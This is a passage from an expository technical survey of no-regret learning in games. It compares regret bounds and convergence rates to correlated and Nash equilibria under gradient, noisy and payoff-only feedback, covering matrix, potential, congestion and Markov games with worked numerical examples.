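The 16 million in the table is more than a learner could lose in a million rounds. Ignoring constant factors, Maiti and colleagues' logarithmic bound for a 2×2 game falls below √T only after about 5 billion rounds when Δ = 0.1, and about 2 quadrillion when Δ = 0.01. Their bound for larger games, which assumes the learner sees the whole noisy matrix, has a constant that can grow exponentially with the number of actions in the equilibrium, although they saw no such growth in simulations with up to 100 actions.

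The logarithmic bound looks even worse once the proven factors are included. After a million rounds of game 1, Ito and colleagues' logarithmic bound for Tsallis-INF limits regret to about 11,000, roughly the same as the algorithm's general √T bound. In game 2 the logarithmic bound is 540,000, nearly 50 times the general one. Both bounds hold, so the learner always has the smaller one as its guarantee, even when the logarithmic bound is loose.

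Zhang's constant C(A) is finite for every game, but the proof gives no formula for it. The algorithm uses a tolerance to decide which strategies are close enough to optimal to build on, and this tolerance shrinks like 1/√(log T), where T is the planned number of rounds. In a 2×2 game, the tolerance is about 0.1 when T is a billion, and reaching 0.01 would require a T with more than a thousand digits. The proof's logarithmic growth begins only once the tolerance is small compared with the differences that matter in the game, and C(A) has to cover all the learner's losses until then.

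## What happens in games with many players and mixed interests?

Players' interests often conflict only in part. Two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment each want to go first, but neither wants a crash. Suppose a driver who goes while the other stops earns 1, a driver who stops earns 0, and both lose 9 if both go.

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always stops. In the third, each driver goes with probability 0.1. Going then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as stopping. The drivers crash in one round out of a hundred.

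### A traffic light as an equilibrium

A traffic light does better by showing green to the first driver and red to the second in half the rounds, and the reverse in the other half. Each driver earns 0.5 per round on average, and nobody crashes. Neither driver gains by disobeying, since a driver who stops at green loses 1 and a driver who runs a red light loses 9.

Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over all players' actions together in which a player who sees only its own drawn action cannot gain by playing something else. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by committing to one fixed action before the draw. A driver who commits to going expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4, and one who commits to stopping expects 0.

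Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when each player has two actions, because a driver who commits to going changes its behaviour only at red lights. With three actions they can differ. Suppose a device picks one of the six outcomes of rock-paper-scissors that are not ties, each with equal probability, and tells each player which action to play. A player who commits to any one action earns 0 on average, as does one who obeys, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play rock knows that the other will play paper or scissors with equal probability. Rock then earns 0 on average and scissors earns 0.5, so this is not a correlated equilibrium.

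Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' draws are independent, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

### Why low regret leads there

Learners don't need a shared signal, such as a traffic light, to correlate their actions, because the record of their past play is a distribution over joint actions. If joint actions are drawn from this record, the most a player can gain on average by committing to one action instead is its regret divided by T, the number of rounds played. So if no player's regret exceeds R, the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within R/T.

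This holds for any number of players and any kind of feedback. Feedback matters only because it limits how small the players can make their regret.

The record has to be of the players' joint actions. In zero-sum games each player can average its own strategies separately, but in other games separate averages can lose the coordination between players. For example, two drivers who have obeyed a traffic light have each gone half the time. If they now chose their actions independently with those probabilities, they would crash in a quarter of all rounds and earn −2 each. To use what they have learned, they would have to pick the same past round and each repeat the action they took in it.

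Players need low swap regret to reach a correlated equilibrium. Swap regret measures how much more a player could have earned by replacing each action, every time it was played, with some other action. In the rock-paper-scissors example, ordinary regret is 0 but swap regret is 0.5 per round.

In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that if every player follows a rule called regret matching, the frequencies of their joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria. After a round in which it showed rock, for example, a player calculates how much more it would have earned, averaged over all rounds so far, if it had shown scissors every time it showed rock. It then switches to scissors with a probability proportional to that gain, and does not switch to scissors if there is no gain. Suppose the player showed rock in a third of the rounds and would have gained 0.5 in each by showing scissors.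 The average gain is then 1/6, and if the proportionality factor is 1/5, the player switches with probability 1/30.

The rule needs the payoffs of actions the player didn't take, but Hart and Mas-Colell's 2001 version needs only the payoffs the player received. To judge scissors as a replacement for rock, the player takes the rounds in which it played scissors and multiplies each payoff by the probability it gave rock in that round divided by the probability it gave scissors. If these probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2, the payoff counts three times. The player also keeps trying every action with a small probability, and the less it explores, the closer the record of play eventually comes to a correlated equilibrium.

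### From T^(1/4) to a constant with gradient feedback

Players who see their exact gradients can use optimism, the forecasting method that speeds up learning in zero-sum games. In 2015, Syrgkanis and colleagues proved that it limits each player's regret to order T^(1/4) in any finite game. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) reduced this to a power of log T for optimistic multiplicative weights, and Soleymani and colleagues reached log T with good dependence on the number of actions in 2025. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, November 2025) still gave (log T)/T as the best known rate of convergence to coarse correlated equilibrium.

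Two 2026 papers, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar) and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos), independently presented algorithms whose regret stays below a constant that does not depend on the game's length T. Other researchers soon improved the constant. In the table, N is the number of players and d is the number of actions per player.

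| Published | Each player's regret is at most of order | Part that depends on T, after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | √N · log d · T^(1/4) | 32 |
| 2021 | N · log d · (log T)⁴ | 36,000 |
| 2025 | N · (log d)² · log T | 14 |
| August 2026 | N²¹ · (log d)⁴ | none |
| September 2026 | N³ · (log d)² | none |
| November 2026 | √N · log d | none |

The 2021 result was a breakthrough in theory, but (log T)⁴ is larger than √T until about 200 billion rounds.

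Mixed interests make the proof harder because a coarse correlated equilibrium requires each player's own regret to be small. In a zero-sum game, a small sum of regrets is enough, since the duality gap depends only on the sum. Liu and colleagues point out that the sum can be small even when one player's regret is large, because another player's large negative regret can cancel it. Negative regret is common in games with mixed interests. At the traffic light, for example, each driver's regret is −0.5 per round.

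Soleymani and colleagues turned this into a method. A player with very negative regret is beating every fixed action, so it can afford to learn more slowly, and its slower movement makes the other players' payoffs easier to forecast. Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, do this with a formula for the step size:

1/step = √(β² + (R/Λ)²),

where R is a smoothed version of the player's regret so far, β is a constant of 128√N, and Λ is 16(1 + ln d). With three players and two actions each, a player whose smoothed regret has reached −6,000 learns at about 71% of its normal speed. This gives the last row of the table.

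The two earlier constant-regret algorithms instead forecast further ahead. Ordinary optimism assumes that the next gradient will equal the last one, while Abbadi and colleagues extrapolate from the last N + 1 gradients, where N is the number of players. In the proof, any forecasting error not yet controlled must come from the movement of a player not yet dealt with, so no such error remains after all N players. But plain extrapolation of order N can amplify fast oscillations by a factor of 2^N, about 1,000 for ten players. Both algorithms therefore give older gradients less and less weight, which in Liu and colleagues' version keeps the amplification below e ≈ 2.7 for any number of players.

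Some such refinement is necessary. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) studies plain optimistic multiplicative weights with a fixed step. With two players, a suitable step keeps regret at order d log d forever, even if their interests are mixed. With three or more players, some games force regret that is exponential in N × d.

A forecast based on the last gradient follows fast oscillations poorly. Dagan and colleagues show that a small oscillation in a player's payoffs changes its regret per round in proportion to 1/2 − cos ω, where ω is the angle the oscillation covers in one round. The forecast therefore helps when a full cycle takes more than six rounds and hurts when it takes fewer, because it lags too far behind. Players with small steps can only create slow cycles directly, but in a large enough game a group of eight actions can drive another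 group to oscillate twice as fast, which drives a third group, and so on. Two players end up in a cycle of four rounds, which raises the regret of a third player whose payoffs depend on them. With only two players, the first player's payoffs change only when the second player moves, and the second moves only when its own payoffs change. The proof for two players uses this loop to limit the oscillations.

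Ha and Luo's theorem has a large constant. It limits regret to 5,120 · √N · ln d when losses lie between 0 and 1, which is about 6,100 for three players with two actions each. Ordinary multiplicative weights, whose regret is at most √(2T ln d), has the better guarantee for about the first 27 million rounds. By then both guarantee a gap of about 0.0002.

For correlated equilibrium, Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2022 that swap regret can stay at order log T. Tsuchiya and colleagues matched this growth in T for players who don't know the scale of their payoffs. Dagan and colleagues report that another 2026 algorithm makes swap regret constant too.

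### Why noise brings back √T

All of these results assume that each player sees the expected payoff of every action, averaged over the other players' probabilities. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, call this assumption unrealistic. Even if players knew each other's probabilities, the number of operations needed to average over all combinations of actions would grow exponentially with the number of players.

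In one example, two players each choose one of two servers, and a player's cost is the number of players on its server. If both choose at random, each server has an expected cost of 1.5, so a player who sees expected costs has no reason to move and has zero regret. But its regret measured on the costs that actually occurred is of order √T over T rounds, as it is against a fair coin in matching pennies, because one server will by chance have been busier than the other.

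More gradient information does not remove this noise. *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2022) studies a class of continuous games that includes all monotone games. When the noise in the gradients has a fixed size, the paper's regret guarantees are no better than those against a hostile opponent, but constant regret is possible when the noise is proportional to the gradient, as when every reading is off by 10%. Gradients shrink toward zero near an equilibrium in the interior of the action set, so proportional noise does too.

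Players with sampled payoffs face noise of a fixed size unless everyone stops randomising and the payoffs themselves are exact. Abbadi and colleagues note that, in this case, lower bounds rule out constant regret in all but very special games. The players can still run EXP3, which guarantees each of them regret of order √T, so the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of T^(-1/2).

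| Feedback | Regret per player | Rate for coarse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | constant | T^(-1) |
| Noisy gradient | √T | T^(-1/2) |
| Sampled payoffs | √T | T^(-1/2) |

For moderate accuracy, learning from payoffs alone is not much slower than learning from gradients. With two actions per player and any number of players, EXP3 needs about 28,000 rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.01 (for play averaged over many runs), twice as many as multiplicative weights needs with gradients. With three players, Ha and Luo's constant-regret theorem guarantees the same gap after about 610,000 rounds, so it is better only when the players want much more accuracy.

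### Smooth games, where a small loss of welfare buys speed

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be a poor outcome for the players as a group. *Accelerated Regularized Learning in Finite N-Person Games* (Lotidis, Giannou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 100 drivers and two roads. The first road always takes 1.1 hours, and the second takes n/100 hours when n drivers use it. The second road never takes more than an hour, so everyone takes it, and the drivers spend 100 hours in total. If 55 drivers took the second road and 45 took the first, the total would be 79.75 hours.

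Economists call the worst possible ratio between the cost at equilibrium and the lowest possible cost the price of anarchy. In games where delays grow linearly with traffic, it is at most 2.5. The proof applies to a larger class of games, called smooth games. Let C be the players' current total cost and C* the lowest possible total. A game is smooth if, whenever each player considers switching alone to its part of the best plan, the costs they would face add up to at most λC* + μC, for fixed numbers λ and μ below 1 in the case of μ. Players without regret do at least as well as they would by switching, so C is at most λC* + μC, which gives

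C ≤ C* · λ/(1 − μ).

For linear delays, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3, which gives a ratio of 2.5. Any regret the players still have adds to this bound. When players see only their payoffs, that extra term would normally shrink like T^(-1/2).

Foster and colleagues make it shrink like (log T)/T by accepting a slightly worse ratio. Many algorithms have regret of at most √(L · A), where L is the player's total cost and A grows slowly or not at all with T. For any ε > 0,

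√(L · A) ≤ εL + A/(4ε).

The first part is a small percentage of the player's cost, and counting it as a welfare loss raises the ratio only slightly. With ε = 0.01, the ratio for linear delays rises from 2.5 to 2.54. The second part is the rest of the regret, and it hardly grows.

When players see the cost of every action against the others' actual choices, A is of order log d, and plain multiplicative weights works. When they see only their own costs, A is of order d log T. EXP3 doesn't seem to have the required property, so Foster and colleagues use importance weighting with a log-barrier. With ten players, ten actions and a million rounds, the remaining error in the average total cost, ignoring constants, is about 0.0035 with full feedback and 0.21 with payoffs alone. The error falls with nearly the same power of T in both cases, but players with payoffs alone need about 60 times as many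 rounds to reach the same error.

The guarantee does not show whether play settles, and it is useful only when the price of anarchy is acceptable. Even if the guarantee holds, the 100 drivers could still spend 25% more time on the road than necessary.

### Potential and congestion games, where play itself settles

The 100 drivers are playing a congestion game, in which players choose resources, such as roads, that can become slower as more players use them. If the drivers arrived one at a time, we could add up the delay each found on arrival. When a driver moves from the first road to the second, where d others are driving, its own delay and this total both change by (d + 1)/100 − 1.1. Whenever any driver reduces its own delay, the total falls by the same amount.

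Game theorists call a game with such a function a potential game. The players act as if they shared a goal, even though none of them cares about the function. Unlike in matching pennies, a sequence of improving moves can't return to its starting point.

Cohen, Heliou and Mertikopoulos used this in 2017 to show that payoff-only learners converge in the last iterate. The players run exponential weights with importance-weighted estimates and explore with a probability that slowly shrinks, and their strategies approach a Nash equilibrium with probability 1. If they explore with a small fixed probability, their strategies get close to an equilibrium. The step size has to shrink as well. *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (2024) points out that with a constant step size, the players' payoffs need not even rise on average in potential games.

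Later work covers more realistic feedback and adds regret guarantees. In traffic, drivers usually learn how long each road on their route took. This semi-bandit feedback gives them more information than the total travel time but less than the delays on every road. Because routes overlap, each trip gives information about many of them. A city of 10 by 10 blocks, for example, has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners but only 220 road segments. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023) gives learning rules for this case that converge to Nash equilibrium and keep regret low. *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) does the same for players who see only noisy costs of their own actions. Its algorithm builds on the Frank–Wolfe method, in which a player moves a small part of the way towards the action that currently looks best.

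A shared potential stops players from cycling, but convergence may still take extremely long. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) gives lower bounds on convergence time that are exponential or worse for a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights.

### Strict equilibria and the gap that protects them

In general games, which need not have a potential, no uncoupled rule of the kind Hart and Mas-Colell studied always reaches Nash equilibrium. In 2021, Giannou and colleagues studied regularised learning, which includes multiplicative weights, when players have only partial information. They showed that the equilibria that attract nearby play are exactly the strict ones, where any player who deviates alone does strictly worse.

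The 100 drivers' equilibrium is strict, because a driver who switched to the first road would lose 0.1 hours. Suppose a driver tries to work out which road is better from noisy delays, and the noise in the difference has variance 1 each round. The evidence in favour of the better road grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the accumulated noise grows only like its square root:

| Rounds | Accumulated advantage of the better road | Typical accumulated noise |
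|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Under multiplicative weights, the probability of the worse action shrinks exponentially in the accumulated advantage, so the noise soon hardly matters.

Players who see only their payoffs have noisier estimates, but the noise is too small to change the outcome. If a player explores with probability n^(-0.4) in round n, the variance of its estimate for the neglected action is of order n^0.4, so the accumulated noise is of order n^0.7. The advantage grows faster, like n.

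Poor information hurts convergence much less here than in continuous games, where payoffs are flat near the best action. Near a strict equilibrium, the payoff gap between the best action and the second best doesn't shrink as the players approach.

### What noise does to mixed equilibria

At a mixed equilibrium, the actions a player randomises between have equal expected payoffs, so no payoff gap builds up faster than the noise. This is why multiplicative weights drifts away from equilibrium in matching pennies even when the opponent keeps tossing a fair coin.

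If the other players are learning too, they react to the drift, but not enough to restore the balance. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) study regularised learning in continuous time, with random shocks to players' accumulated payoffs. In every game and at every noise level, each player repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy, the first time within finite time. If play converges, it converges to a pure Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, and players there circle the mixed equilibrium at a constant distance without noise but drift away from it on average with noise.

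Even if a game has no strict equilibrium, play can still settle into some of its actions. Cauvin and colleagues show that a set of actions attracts nearby play exactly when it is closed under better replies, meaning no player can do at least as well by leaving it. For example, if we add a third option to matching pennies that always loses 5 for the player who chooses it and gives the other player nothing, the players learn to avoid it but keep moving between heads and tails.

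These results apply to learners who only add up their payoffs. The algorithms that reach mixed equilibria from noisy feedback in zero-sum games also add a penalty, which fades over time and pulls players back towards the middle of the strategy space. Cauvin and colleagues' result shows why these algorithms need something like this penalty.

### Accelerated learning and its limits

Lotidis and colleagues found a way to approach strict equilibria even faster. Their method adds momentum to exponential weights. The player keeps a running total p of its estimated payoffs, as usual, but then adds p itself to a second total y in each round:

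p ← p + γ · (estimated payoffs), y ← y + γ · p,

where γ is the step size. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(y). If one action is always better by 1, its lead in p grows like the number of rounds n, and its lead in y grows like n²/2. With γ = 0.1, the worse action's odds after 100 rounds are about e^(−50), compared with e^(−10) under ordinary exponential weights. Mathematicians call this superlinear convergence, because the error shrinks by a larger factor in each successive round.

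The rate is of order exp(−cγ²T²/2) for all three kinds of feedback that Lotidis and colleagues consider, where c is half the smallest payoff gap at the equilibrium. Noise adds only a smaller term to the exponent, of order T^(5/3) if players see what every action would have earned and T^(9/5) if they see only their own payoff.

For payoff-only players, however, the rate describes the strategy the algorithm tracks, not the one the players use. They mix the tracked strategy with uniform play, and the uniform share can shrink no faster than about n^(-1/2). If it shrinks like n^(-0.4), a player with two actions still makes the wrong choice in about 1.3% of rounds around round 10,000. Momentum makes the tracked strategy's error negligible, but the strategies players use converge only as fast as the uniform share shrinks.

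The guarantees are also local and hold only if the players start within a region around the equilibrium whose width is roughly proportional to the gap. With noisy feedback, they hold only with probability 1 − δ even then. Better algorithms can't generally remove the need to start nearby, because a game can have several strict equilibria. At the crossing, each driver prefers to go as long as the other goes less than 10% of the time. If one driver starts above 10% and the other below, the gradients lead to the equilibrium where the driver who started above 10% always goes. If both start at 50%, both learn to go less often until they fall below 10%, and then both start to go more often again. Chance differences between them then decide which driver ends up always going.

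The simulations in the paper don't test this. One uses the 100 drivers, for whom the second road is better whatever the others do. The other is a zero-sum game in which one of the first player's actions is always best, so the second player only has to learn the best reply to it. Each game has a single equilibrium, which players can find from almost any starting point. In both games, the accelerated method reaches the equilibrium faster than exponential weights. Both methods do worse when players see only the payoff of the action they chose than when they see the payoffs of every action.

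## Does the comparison change when the game has states?

In the games so far, the payoff functions stay the same from round to round. In a Markov game, or stochastic game, the players' actions also determine which game they play next. For two-player zero-sum games, the best known last-iterate rates are the same with and without states, at T^(-1) with exact gradients and T^(-1/4) with payoffs alone. But the payoff-only result for Markov games dates only from October 2026, and the constants are far larger with states under both kinds of feedback.

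### A game with two states

According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), Lloyd Shapley defined these games in 1953 and proved that they have a stationary equilibrium, in which each player's mixed strategy depends only on the current state. A policy is a set of mixed strategies, one for each state.

Suppose two players start in a state called Home, where they play matching pennies for 1 point. If both show heads, they move to a second state, Bonus. Otherwise they stay at Home. In Bonus, the second player loses 5.5 points to the first whatever either of them does, and they return to Home. A point in the next round is worth 0.8 points now, so the discount factor γ is 0.8.

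At equilibrium, Home is worth 2.5 to the first player and Bonus is worth 5.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 7.5. Adding the discounted value of the next state to each payoff gives the game that the players really face at Home:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 7 | −1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 1 |
| Tails | −1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 1 | 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3 |

In this local game, each player shows heads with probability 0.25, and the first player expects 2.5, which matches the value of Home. Someone who knows all the payoffs and transitions can find such values by guessing them, solving the local games, replacing the guesses with the results and repeating. Each repetition multiplies the error by at most γ, so here 21 repetitions reduce it at least a hundredfold.

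### Why payoff-only learning is harder

A payoff-only player in a Markov game sees the current state, its own payoff and the next state, so it can learn about a state only by going there. Play moves from Home to Bonus only when both players show heads. At equilibrium this happens in one Home round out of 16, so they spend one round in 17 in Bonus. If each showed heads 1% of the time, they would get there about once in 10,000 rounds, and either player could prevent it by never showing heads.

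The local games also change as the players learn. A player who starts by valuing both states at zero faces ordinary matching pennies at Home and should show heads half the time. As it learns what Bonus is worth, the equilibrium probability of heads falls to 0.25. The values also depend on the opponent's learning. If both players tossed fair coins forever, Home would be worth 4.6 and Bonus 9.2, so payoffs collected against a beginner poorly estimate what each state is worth later.

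### When players see expected payoffs in every state

Full information removes the first difficulty, because players can update their strategies in states they haven't visited. In Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, each player runs optimistic multiplicative weights with an entropy bonus in every state and updates the values of the states more slowly. The strategies approach the equilibrium of the game with the bonus at a linear rate. With a small enough bonus, the duality gap of the original game falls to ε after about

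S / ((1 − γ)⁵ · ε)

updates, where S is the number of states. This is a rate of T^(-1) in the last iterate. With two states, γ = 0.8 and payoffs between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.01 takes 625,000 updates, leaving out constants and logarithms. Most of that comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 3,125. Cai and colleagues point out a further cost, which is that the players have to tell each other the entropy of their strategies.

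With more players and mixed interests, finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, so researchers usually aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yorulmaz and Basar reach one at a rate of (log T)/T in games played in repeated episodes of fixed length. The previous best rate was (log T)⁵/T. After a million episodes, the new expression is about 0.000014 and the old one is about 0.5.

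Their players run a version of Soleymani and colleagues' algorithm separately for each state and step. They need one oracle for the expected payoff of each of their actions and another for the probabilities of the next state after each action, both averaged over what the other players are doing. The result is an average over past play, so the players need shared randomness to use it, as in games without states.

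### Learning along one trajectory

Without such oracles, the players get one payoff and one transition per round, in their current state. Wei, Lee and colleagues gave the first convergence rate for this kind of feedback in 2021, but their method requires players to hold their strategies fixed for a number of rounds and then update them in all states at once. That number depends on how long the game takes to return to a state, and the players have to know this time in advance.

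Cai and colleagues removed these requirements in 2023. In each state, their players run the algorithm that the same paper uses for matrix games, EXP3-IX with an entropy bonus. A player stores a mixed strategy, a visit count and a value estimate V for each state. After each round it forms the target

payoff + γ · V(next state),

and uses this in place of the payoff in its strategy update. It also moves its value estimate for the state it has just left a fraction α of the way towards the target. Suppose the first player values Home at 2 and Bonus at 6, and both players show heads. The target is 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8, so with α = 0.1 the value of Home rises to 2.38. The fraction α shrinks almost as fast as one over the number of visits.

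The convergence proof assumes that the game is irreducible, meaning that under any pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number L. The two-state game violates this, because a player who never shows heads keeps the game at Home forever. If a random event also moved the players from Home to Bonus in 5% of rounds, L would be 20. Irreducibility keeps the gap between visits to a state short, so the other states' values change only a few times between visits. The players have also visited those other states often enough that each change is small. Together, these limit how much a state's local game can change from one visit to the next.

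Under this assumption, the gap in every round t is at most of order t^(-1/(9+ν)) with high probability, for any ν > 0. A smaller ν gives a better exponent but a much larger constant, because the bound contains a factor of L^(2+1/ν). With L = 20, lowering ν from 1 to 0.1 improves the exponent from 1/10 to 1/9.1 but raises this factor from 8,000 to 4 × 10^15. The same algorithm converges at a rate of t^(-1/8) in matrix games, so the moving values make the exponent only a little worse.

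Without irreducibility, the players need a reason to visit neglected states. Cai and colleagues add a bonus that makes each player optimistic about rarely visited states. They prove a weaker property, path convergence, at a rate of t^(-1/10). They measure it by taking the local game in each visited state, assuming equilibrium play from the next round on, and averaging the duality gaps over all rounds so far. When this average goes to zero, the players use near-equilibrium strategies in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The guarantee doesn't cover states that play no longer reaches, where the strategies may still be poor.

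### Smoothed best responses

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, take a different approach, in which each player keeps moving towards its best response to what the opponent seems to be doing. For every state, a player stores a mixed strategy π, an estimate q of what each of its own actions is worth, and a value v. In the two-state game, that is ten numbers. In each round the player does three things:

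1. It moves its strategy in every state a fraction β of the way towards the smoothed best response, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(q/τ). The number τ is called the temperature.
2. It draws an action from the new strategy for the current state.
3. It moves q for that state and action a fraction α of the way towards payoff + γ · v(next state).

After K rounds of this inner loop, the player sets each state's value to the average of q under its current strategy and starts the next inner loop. The local games therefore stay fixed for K rounds at a time.

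In the inner loop, the strategies have to change more slowly than the estimates, because q can only track an opponent whose strategy is nearly fixed. An earlier algorithm of this type for matrix games achieved this with two time scales, letting β/α shrink to zero. Chen and colleagues show that a small constant ratio is enough, so the strategies and the estimates can share a single time scale. Using the softmax rule instead of the exact best response ensures that the player keeps trying every action.

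When each player keeps its own value estimates, the local games are no longer exactly zero-sum. If the first player values Bonus at 7.5 and the second values it at −7, their payoffs in the local games at Home don't add up to zero. This mismatch shrinks by a factor of γ with each outer loop, apart from new estimation errors. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate in Markov games to this mismatch. Reaching a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds there, compared with 1/ε in matrix games.

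Those counts don't include the bias that arises because the players approach the equilibrium of the smoothed game, not the true one. At Home, with the values held at 2.5 and 7.5, players with τ = 1 settle at 0.42 and 0.21 instead of 0.25 each, which leaves a gap of 0.42. With τ = 0.1 they settle at 0.26 and 0.24, and the gap is 0.055. The bias can be as large as 2τ · ln m in a matrix game with m actions per player, and its bound in a Markov game is of order τ · ln m / (1 − γ)².

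Lowering the temperature τ reduces the bias, but it also reduces exploration. To guarantee a bias of at most 0.01 in a matrix game with two actions, τ has to be about 0.007. The proof then guarantees only that each action has probability at least 10^(-120). The number of rounds needed to get within ε of the true equilibrium is therefore exponential in 1/ε, so the fast rates don't contradict the T^(-1/4) limit for matrix games.

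Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, fix this by mixing the smoothed best response with a share τ of uniform play. The expected gap then falls to ε after about 1/ε⁸ rounds. Leaving out constants, the main errors in their bound are

τ, √α / τ^(3/2) and β / (ατ²).

To make all three of order ε, the players need τ = ε, α = ε⁵ and β = ε⁸. A strategy that moves by a fraction β per round needs about 1/β rounds to change substantially, which is 10^16 rounds for a gap of 0.01.

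The 2024 theorem also needs a stronger assumption than the 2023 version, which required only that some pair of policies makes the game visit all states without a fixed period. The two-state game meets the 2023 requirement, for example when both players flip fair coins. The 2024 theorem requires the same of every pair of deterministic policies, and the two-state game does not meet that requirement. If both players always show tails, they never reach Bonus, and if both always show heads, they alternate between the two states forever.

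### Matching the matrix-game rate

Zhang's *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (October 2026) proves a last-iterate rate of t^(-1/4). Each player sees the current state, its own action and payoff, and the next state, but not the opponent's actions or strategies. The players exchange no messages and share no random seed. However, they know the set of states, the discount factor and the number of actions on both sides in advance, so the algorithm is not uncoupled in Maiti and colleagues' strict sense.

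The players also know that their payoffs are opposite, so each can work out the other's payoff from its own. Because both also start from the same numbers and see the same states, they compute identical value estimates throughout. The local games therefore stay exactly zero-sum, unlike those in Chen and colleagues' scheme.

Cai and colleagues use one value estimate both to average out noise, which should happen quickly, and to define the local games, which should change slowly. Zhang's algorithm instead uses a fast moving average to track the targets in each state and a separate, slow estimate to define the local games. The slow estimate changes by a small, capped amount, and only after the players have visited every state at least once since its last change. The algorithm updates the strategies using a log-barrier penalty like the one that gives the T^(-1/4) convergence rate in matrix games.

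Let τ now be the strength of this penalty. Leaving out constants, the moving average uses steps of τ², so its noise is about τ. The strategies take steps of τ³, small enough for the average to track, and the values take steps of τ⁴, small enough for the strategies to track. After each full tour of the states, the penalty can shrink by only a fraction of about τ⁴, and it shrinks more slowly while the two estimates disagree. Reaching strength τ therefore takes about 1/τ⁴ tours. Under Cai and colleagues' irreducibility assumption, a tour takes on the order of L + 1 rounds. Since the gap is proportional to τ, the gap shrinks like t^(-1/4).

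| Method | Rate of the gap | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Lee and colleagues | T^(-1/8) | 10^16 | final round, high probability |
| Chen and colleagues, with uniform play | T^(-1/8) | 10^16 | final round, expected gap |
| Cai and colleagues | just under T^(-1/9) | over 10^18 | every round, high probability |
| Zhang | T^(-1/4) | 10^8 | every round, high probability |

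A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the lower bound that Fiegel and colleagues proved also applies to Markov games, and no payoff-only algorithm can improve on the exponent 1/4 with high probability. In some Markov games the next state reveals the opponent's action, as when a move to Bonus shows that both players chose heads. The lower bound still holds because Markov games include those with one state, where the next state reveals nothing. For the expected gap, the lower bound in matrix games is T^(-1/3), and none of these methods reaches it.

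The round counts in the table leave out constants, and states make those much larger. Zhang's bound is of order

(A + B) · (L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) · t^(1/4)),

where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. With two actions each, L = 20 and γ = 0.8, the bound reaches 0.01 after about 10^18 rounds, even without its numerical constant and logarithms. For a single state and no future to consider, the same formula gives 26 billion. Discounting accounts for a factor of about 2 million in the difference, and travelling between states for a factor of 21.

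## Can players reach equilibrium without knowing each other's goals?

Zhang's players in Markov games can keep identical value estimates because they know that their payoffs are opposite. Firms, drivers and bidders usually know much less about what the others want. A player can be ignorant of the other players' payoff functions, of their actions, or of what its own untried actions would have earned. Feedback removes some of this ignorance:

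| Feedback | What the others want | What the others did | What untried actions would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | unknown | unknown | known |
| Payoff plus actions | unknown | known | learned by trying them |
| Payoff only | unknown | unknown | learned by trying them, but soon out of date |

None of these kinds of feedback shows a player what the others want. Players can still converge to equilibrium in zero-sum and monotone games, but in other games, not knowing each other's goals can keep them from ever converging.

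### A strategy that depends on someone else's payoffs

Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 for differing from player 2 and 0 for matching. The same rule applies to player 2 against player 3, and to player 3 against player 1. The only equilibrium is for all three to toss fair coins.

Hart and Mas-Colell build their 2003 theorem on this game and its close variants. Suppose player 1 earns 1.1 instead of 1 when it shows heads and player 2 shows tails. In equilibrium, player 2 must then show heads with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524, because heads and tails are worth the same to player 1 only at that probability. Players 1 and 3 still show heads with probability 1/2. Player 2's equilibrium strategy has changed, although its own payoffs are the same.

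Suppose the players follow an uncoupled rule, in which no player's updates can depend on the others' payoffs, and are at (0.5, 0.524, 0.5). This is the variant's equilibrium, so a rule that converges to it must keep player 2 at 0.524. Player 2 has the same payoffs and sees the same strategies in the original game, so it also stays at 0.524 in that game, although it should return to 0.5. The same argument applies to every small change in player 1's payoffs. Near the original game's equilibrium, player 2 therefore never corrects its own deviations while the others are at 0.5, and by symmetry neither do the other two players.

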